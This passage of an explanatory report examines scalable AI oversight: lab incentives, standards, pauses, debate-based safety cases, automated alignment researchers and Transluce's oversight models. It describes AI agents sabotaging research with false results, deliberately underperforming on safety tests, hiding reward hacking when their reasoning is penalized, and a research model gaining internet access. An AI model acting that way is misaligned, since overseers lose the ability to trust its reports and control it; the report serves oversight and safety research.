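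Requiring a scheme that doesn't work well could also be expensive for little benefit. The two-lab game assumed that the scheme removed all the harm. Suppose it only reduces the harm each lab adds from 15 to 12. If both labs adopt it, each gets 50 − 5 − 24 = 21, only 1 more than if both skip. But a lab now gains 22 by skipping, so the penalty has to be more than twice as large as before.

At the London workshop, Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI argued that the main obstacle to coordination on safety is the lack of a standard rather than of solutions, because companies and governments can't hold each other accountable without a shared definition of a safe system. Gleave proposed standards modelled on civil and nuclear engineering, judged by assurance, auditability and efficiency. Developers would build systems from separate modules, use experimentally confirmed rules of thumb,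 and test the whole system.

Gleave's examples include layered defenses and probes that detect deception. A lab can add these to a finished model and measure how often they fail, much as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Gleave is probably right that labs could adopt more such tools now. The argument is weaker for debate. An auditor could confirm that a lab had run debates and measure how much compute they used, but nobody has shown how much assurance debates provide on work that people can't check.

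A standard could test how well a lab's grader catches errors instead of requiring a particular oversight method. Auditors could plant errors in finished work, as OpenAI did to train CriticGPT, and measure how many the grader accepted. Each lab could then meet the standard with debate, a better single judge or more expert review, whichever was cheapest. This test would suit code and mathematics. For research plans, auditors would first need plans they knew were flawed, and a grader might catch planted errors yet miss the kind that a model learns to hide.

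Another option is to test the staff. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which staff explain a piece of AI-assisted research to an independent auditor without help from AI. If they can't, they must stop developing that piece and any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. The audits take staff time, but they can cover just a sample of the work and don't depend on any oversight scheme. They wouldn't show whether the model's reward was accurate, but they could reveal that nobody at the lab understood how the reward worked.

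Existing standards do not address such questions. Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, check that a company has management processes, and both Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates. US bank regulators have detailed rules for managing the risks of statistical models, but they left generative AI out of their 2026 revision because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

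Gillian Hadfield, who spoke at the same workshop, wants independent organizations to verify whether AI systems meet safety standards, and would also use tort liability, insurance and government purchasing rules. An advantage of liability is that courts don't need to know in advance which oversight scheme works. In the original two-lab game, if each lab that skips oversight had to compensate the other for the 15 of harm it adds, a lab would do better by 5 if it paid for oversight, whatever the other lab did. But a lab can't pay more than it owns, so liability is least useful against the worst catastrophes.

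A proven oversight scheme could enter the law without a new statute. California and New York both require developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate industry consensus best practices. If several labs adopted debate and it worked, the others would find it harder to leave out. But the requirement wouldn't get the first lab to try debate, because it only covers practices that labs already accept.

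### What labs have done voluntarily

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web reported in November that the organizers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited that decision. An unconditional promise to pause makes a lab the lone payer in the two-lab game, with a payoff of 10, so it is the kind of promise a lab is most likely to abandon as competition gets harder. A promise to pause if rivals do the same would be easier to keep, but the labs would need a way to check on one another.

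Nine months later, Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new one for capabilities research.

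This is better evidence than a pledge, because the lab gave up time in a close race. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay. In its response to Amodei's announcement, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks. A lab can apparently make a conspicuous sacrifice without falling far behind, and for the same reason the sacrifice may improve safety little unless the lab uses the time well.

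Six weeks could be enough time for some oversight. If reinforcement learning normally takes four weeks, as it did for Beam, a scheme that made it take 2.5 times as long would add six weeks on the same chips. Debate might triple that four-week period if a lab used it on every task, which would add eight weeks. Anthropic has not said that it will use the six weeks for oversight.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's most recent pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a failure in which a research model gained limited internet access. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures limit the damage a misbehaving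 model can do, but they don't make its training reward more accurate.

OpenAI also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It reviews a model before moving it from research to internal use, and again before release. Safety cases could create demand for better oversight without requiring a particular method, because a lab that had to explain why its grader was reliable on work its experts couldn't check would have a reason to look for evidence. Researchers have sketched a safety case based on debate, one such method.

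Who judges a safety case matters, because OpenAI would bear the cost of rejecting its own. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group estimates, from its own judgment, that this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, but this system is much stronger than internal review.

### Who would have to agree

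Irving told 80,000 Hours that an agreement to slow AI development might need "less than 10 people in the world", including the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. Irving finds it hard to say whether a lab should slow down alone. Doing so might bring the others much closer to agreeing, but lab heads don't want to hear that argument. Irving sees some merit in their preference for acting together but also calls it "very convenient".

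It is encouraging that only a few people would need to agree, but they would also have to bind everyone who could catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. Most of those programs were far from the frontier, so an agreement among the leading labs could work for a while, and for longer if it covered the chips that newcomers need.

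Irving was also talking about slowing down rather than adopting debate or any other scheme. The two are related because Irving expects that the alignment methods that work may be slower than those that don't, and that even a little government pressure could make it possible to use the slower ones. But a slowdown doesn't require agreement on which method is best, and labs could use the time to test several.

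It is also easier to verify. Irving expects that a treaty would need technical monitoring, human audits and inspections, and that it would not affect every developer equally. Inspectors could learn a lot about a large training run from the number of chips it uses. But they would need access to the training code to find out whether those chips were running debates or just generating more rollouts, and labs guard that code closely from rivals and, in an international agreement, from foreign governments.

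## Oversight research that labs do not deploy

Sceptics conclude that research on unused oversight schemes doesn't reduce the risk from the models labs build. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has in effect bet against that conclusion by granting up to $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment and plans no large training runs.

### A nonprofit outside the labs

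Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Geoffrey Irving is its chief scientist. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured post in mathematics to work at Timaeus. The organization aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028.

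The grant is $108 million up front, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and compute needs. Resolution will spend it on researchers, AI systems that help with the research, and small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution could not afford to demonstrate debate at a frontier lab's scale. At the prices used earlier, generating a 100,000-token rollout and holding a full debate about it costs about $17, so the whole $108 million would cover about 6.3 million such rollouts, or 6% of the number used to train Beam.

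Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants reasons to expect that it will be safe. It says most of the labs' alignment work is reactive and produces methods that work but give little insight into when they will fail. One alternative is an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behavior acceptably rare, given enough training time and data. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

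Resolution's founders considered joining a lab, where they would have had access to models and seen how the lab trains them. They stayed outside partly because "we might need to yell" if they find only obstacles. They also think that safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that they too would have been drawn into urgent work on current models. But labs may refuse to share their strongest models with a nonprofit that lacks very good security, so Resolution's access to the best research tools may depend on companies it has to criticize.

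Resolution is spreading its money over several research areas because any of them could fail. If it funded six areas, each with an independent 10% chance of producing a useful result, the chance of at least one success would be 47%. But every result also has to reach a lab or government in time to matter. If the chance of that were 50% for all the areas together, the overall chance would fall to about 23%, and adding more areas could not raise it above 50%.

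### Finding problems before labs meet them

Labs usually study future AI by training the most advanced models they can. Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers can also design a small experiment to reproduce an effect they expect in much stronger systems, or describe such a system mathematically and work out how a training method would behave. Neither approach requires a frontier lab's compute.

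One precedent is the discovery of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. They came to light in experiments Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems. Barnes fixed several other flaws in the debate rules but could not fix this one. The experiments needed no AI debaters, yet they exposed a problem that could affect much stronger systems, and theorists have since designed new versions of debate to address it.

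Knowing about an obstacle like this can be useful even if nobody solves it. A lab might collect more data, proceed more carefully or drop the method, and researchers looking for a replacement know which problem the new method has to solve.

It is hard to know whether a result from a small experiment or a simple mathematical model will hold in a real system. Irving gives two examples of training that failed to carry over. Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022, had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems after the team also trained it on poetry. A Go program trained to beat one weak opponent learns bad habits and loses badly to a strong one.

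Irving uses these examples to question the labs' confidence that good behavior will extend to superintelligence, but they are equally a reason for caution about Resolution's experiments, because a method that works in a toy setting may fail in a frontier model. An obstacle found in a toy setting may not carry over either, since nobody knows how often real research questions produce obfuscated arguments. But a lab that hears about a possible obstacle can test for it, which takes far fewer resources than adopting a new training method on trust.

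### From a proof to a training run

Irving also wants to tell labs which oversight methods to try. Debate and model self-supervision have many possible versions, and labs choose among them mostly by experiment. Resolution would look for an obstacle that makes one version fail but not another, show this in theory and in small experiments, and advise labs to scale up the version that overcomes it. It wouldn't expect the method to be perfectly tuned, because outsiders can't see much of a lab's training system.

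Kenton and colleagues found that tuning is a large part of the work of training a model with debate. Their evidence that such training could make a model more accurate came eight years after debate was first proposed. Resolution itself says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. Irving says labs used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but still do hardly any.

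Labs would probably build a better grader without outside research if it raised their models' scores. Outside research therefore has the most to add where poor oversight does not affect those scores.

Irving's account of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shows why labs tend to catch mistakes that make a model weak. During development, one version looked superhuman when it played against itself and its predecessors, then lost heavily to a person. The developers made a change and tried again. A lab can recover from this kind of mistake, but it may get no second attempt after one that produces a misaligned superintelligence. Irving imagines that each kind of mistake has a 20% chance of occurring in a given model. If the chances were independent, a lab that built three such models would waste an average of 0.6 of a generation on mistakes that weaken a model, and the chance of at least one takeover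 would be 49%.

This argument shows why labs should want the advice, but they may not take it. A lab that sees no gain in its scores has little reason to accept a slower method. Theory is most likely to influence the choice when two methods cost about the same and perform equally well on every test the lab can run, because the lab then gives up almost nothing by choosing the one with better theoretical support.

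### A slower method for a pause

A method that is too slow to use while labs are racing might be usable during a pause. Irving imagines labs pausing for at least a few months just before they train a very dangerous model, and moving resources from capabilities to safety during that time.

The pause has to be long enough to train a model with the method. A reinforcement learning run that normally takes four weeks would take 12 weeks on the same chips if debate only tripled the computation, which would just fit a 13-week pause. If debate also needed four times as many training steps, the run would take 48 weeks. Extra chips from capabilities research would shorten the run in either case. But a lab could hardly develop debate from scratch during the pause, so someone has to do most of the research beforehand, while no lab wants to use it.

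That research may still finish too late. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years after August 2026, and Resolution doesn't expect to reach its target size until mid-2028, close to the start of that period. Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would leave even less time. On these forecasts, a method that needs five more years will come too late unless governments or labs slow AI development. A pause is also less useful if nobody has an oversight method to try during it, so oversight research and efforts to slow development make each other more valuable.

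An unused method can also go out of date. Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training since 2024, so a debate method tuned for that year would need a lot of work to fit a lab's system today. Results about which kinds of argument a debate can settle should last longer than recommended settings.

### A safety case based on debate

Oversight research can also supply the argument for a safety case, which OpenAI now requires. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, outlines a safety case for a system trained by debate. Irving and Jacob Pfau, who both later helped found Resolution, were co-authors. In the sketch, four ingredients together solve *outer alignment*, the problem of designing a reward that favors the behavior people want: debate, good human input, a solution to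 obfuscated arguments, and *exploration guarantees*, meaning assurance that training has tried enough strategies to find the strong ones.

A good reward is only part of the case, since a model may not learn what the reward favors, or may stop behaving that way after release. The sketch considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It relies on four claims:

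| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent has learned to debate well | Exploration guarantees and tests against strong opponents | Debate training works on mathematics, but models can sustain only a couple of turns and critics often quibble |
| An agent that debates well is mostly honest | A solution to obfuscated arguments, and accurate human judgments | Prover-estimator debate covers only stable arguments, and specialists often disagree about research plans |
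| The agent stays honest in use | Continued training on new work after release | No lab has reported using debate in this way |
| The setting tolerates some errors | Limits on the harm that one false result can do | Depends on how the lab uses the agent |

The second claim is the hardest to support. A lab can measure how often a debater wins, but the link between winning and honesty depends on the theory and on judges being right often enough. The fourth claim is easier to support because a lab can make it true, for instance by having someone repeat an important experiment before acting on the result. This claim also means the safety case does not cover an agent that could cause a catastrophe with a single action, which would need a different argument.

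Under the third claim, debate costs more because a lab has to keep holding debates while the agent works, rather than stopping when training ends as it normally could. If the lab debated a random 1% of the agent's work, at 2.4 times the cost of producing that work, debate would add about 2.4% to the cost of running the agent. Whether 1% is enough depends on how quickly the agent might become dishonest, which nobody has measured.

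The sketch is useful even to a lab that never adopts debate, because it divides the vague question of whether an oversight scheme works into claims that people can examine separately. A lab that trained its research agent with a single AI judge would have to defend similar claims, probably with less theory to support them. But if the lab reviews its own safety cases, it may never have to do so, because it could accept an easier argument, such as that its monitors would catch any sabotage.

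### Handing the work to automated researchers

If AI systems can do alignment research, a half-finished research program may be worth much more than it looks, because human researchers would define the problems and the AI systems would do most of the remaining work. This possibility is also the best answer to the objection that oversight research will arrive too late.

Anthropic's research gives some reason for optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten measurable alignment failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor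 checked their code for shortcuts.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on the seven failures for which people also submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, as much as 6.4 hours of one researcher's time.

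The comparison favored the agents. People could not revise the idea they submitted, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so looks somewhat better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The winning methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

They found that agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This is evidence against the idea that automated researchers need people to prepare a research program for them. But people had already chosen the benchmarks that defined progress, and when the agents optimized only one benchmark, the results did not generalize.

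An earlier Anthropic study examined how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a central problem in scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that after 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, AI agents had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical, and say that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. But the agents could improve steadily because the researchers had the correct answers and could score every attempt, which a lab that needs scalable oversight for research plans cannot do.

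Bowkis and colleagues (2026) consider this harder kind of work in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. By Chen and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgment miss its errors. Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly to avoid this danger.

Discussing the paper with 80,000 Hours, Irving added that capabilities research is easier to automate because a lab can measure each improvement and build on it. An experiment that reduces reward hacking in today's models may reveal little about superintelligence, and AI systems could run thousands of such experiments without any person or AI working out when the results stop applying. This could happen even if the automated researchers aren't scheming, as long as they make mistakes that their supervisors can't see.

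The two positions are compatible because automated researchers can already reduce failures that people know how to measure, while Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with problems that nobody can score. Scalable oversight includes both kinds. An agent could tune debate on mathematics problems with known answers, removing much of the labor that now deters labs from using it. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that automated researchers will do a huge amount of such testing. Automated researchers are much less able to judge whether debate that works on mathematics will also work on research plans. In *TASTE*, the best model agreed with specialists about research proposals only 60% of the time.

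Resolution suggests that theory could help because a computer can check a proof. It cites AI's progress in mathematics, including the recent disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. If a research result depends on ten separate judgments and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. If a proof checker can settle six of them, the other four will all be right 66% of the time.

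The judgments that remain may be the most important ones. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and a proof checker can't tell whether a definition of honesty captures what people care about. In prover-estimator debate, the first definition of a stable argument caused an error that a computer could have caught, but it would have missed a definition that was consistent and irrelevant. Resolution does not express confidence that automation will work in time.

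### Training a model to oversee other models

Transluce, another nonprofit, plans to build an oversight system outside the labs. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model on a very large number of experiments on another AI system, the "subject model". People could then ask the trained model, for example, when the subject model deliberately underperforms, or whether the subject model has a goal it wouldn't admit to.

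The oversight model would turn each question into a short computer program. To look for deliberate underperformance, the program could give the subject model 20 tasks, with and without a label marking them as a safety test, and have a judge score the answers from 0 to 10. The program would report a problem if answers to the unlabeled tasks averaged more than 1.5 points higher. The oversight model would learn to predict the results of such programs and to find tasks that would produce a given result.

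Running the program gives the true result, which gets around the shortage of correct answers. Steinhardt therefore says the training data can never be "wrong". The data can still be irrelevant. For example, if the judge prefers longer answers, the program will accurately measure a difference in length but label it a difference in skill. People could read the program to look for such flaws, which is easier than judging the subject model's work directly, but they would still have to notice what is missing.

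Transluce's plan avoids some of the obstacles to adopting debate. Its model would examine a finished system, so a lab could try it, like an audit, without changing the training reward. But many of the proposed experiments require reading or altering the subject model's internal activity. Transluce can do that with open models but would need the labs' cooperation for the leading closed ones.

### Evidence for slowing down

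Research that fails to produce a usable method could still give people a reason to slow down. Irving wants Resolution to publish the obstacles it finds throughout its work, and to celebrate them as much as its successes. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, already do this. Some of their best-known results show that whole families of techniques can't settle whether P equals NP, the field's most famous open question.

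The difficulty of alignment partly determines how much of Resolution's value depends on these warnings. In August 2026, Irving debated that difficulty for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The transcript (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*) begins with Yudkowsky suggesting that aligning superintelligence is beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signaled strong disagreement.

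Irving isn't confident that the labs will succeed, and called their current mixture of approaches "very dicey" on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The hope is that the field is young and has barely tried most approaches, so talented newcomers might find the right definitions within six months or a year. That is a reason to fund the search, but weak evidence about what it will find. Yudkowsky's view is a reason to expect most proposed methods to fail, and a safety case built on one of them might even do harm by reassuring people. Obstacles would be worth finding on either view, because Yudkowsky could use them to argue for stopping, and Irving could use them to argue for a pause and to look for a better method.

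If Resolution publishes an obstacle instead of a solution, the labs can still say that it didn't look hard enough or that its mathematical model was unrealistic. Irving thinks decades of successful experiments have made it hard for labs to take theory seriously, and the most worrying obstacles may not appear in any model that exists today.

Labs are more likely to take a result seriously if they can reproduce it themselves. OpenAI and Google both found that penalizing a model's reasoning made it mention its reward hacking less, and both avoid such penalties. This is the closest precedent for what Resolution's warnings are meant to achieve, but the evidence came from the labs' own experiments on models much like the ones they were already building.
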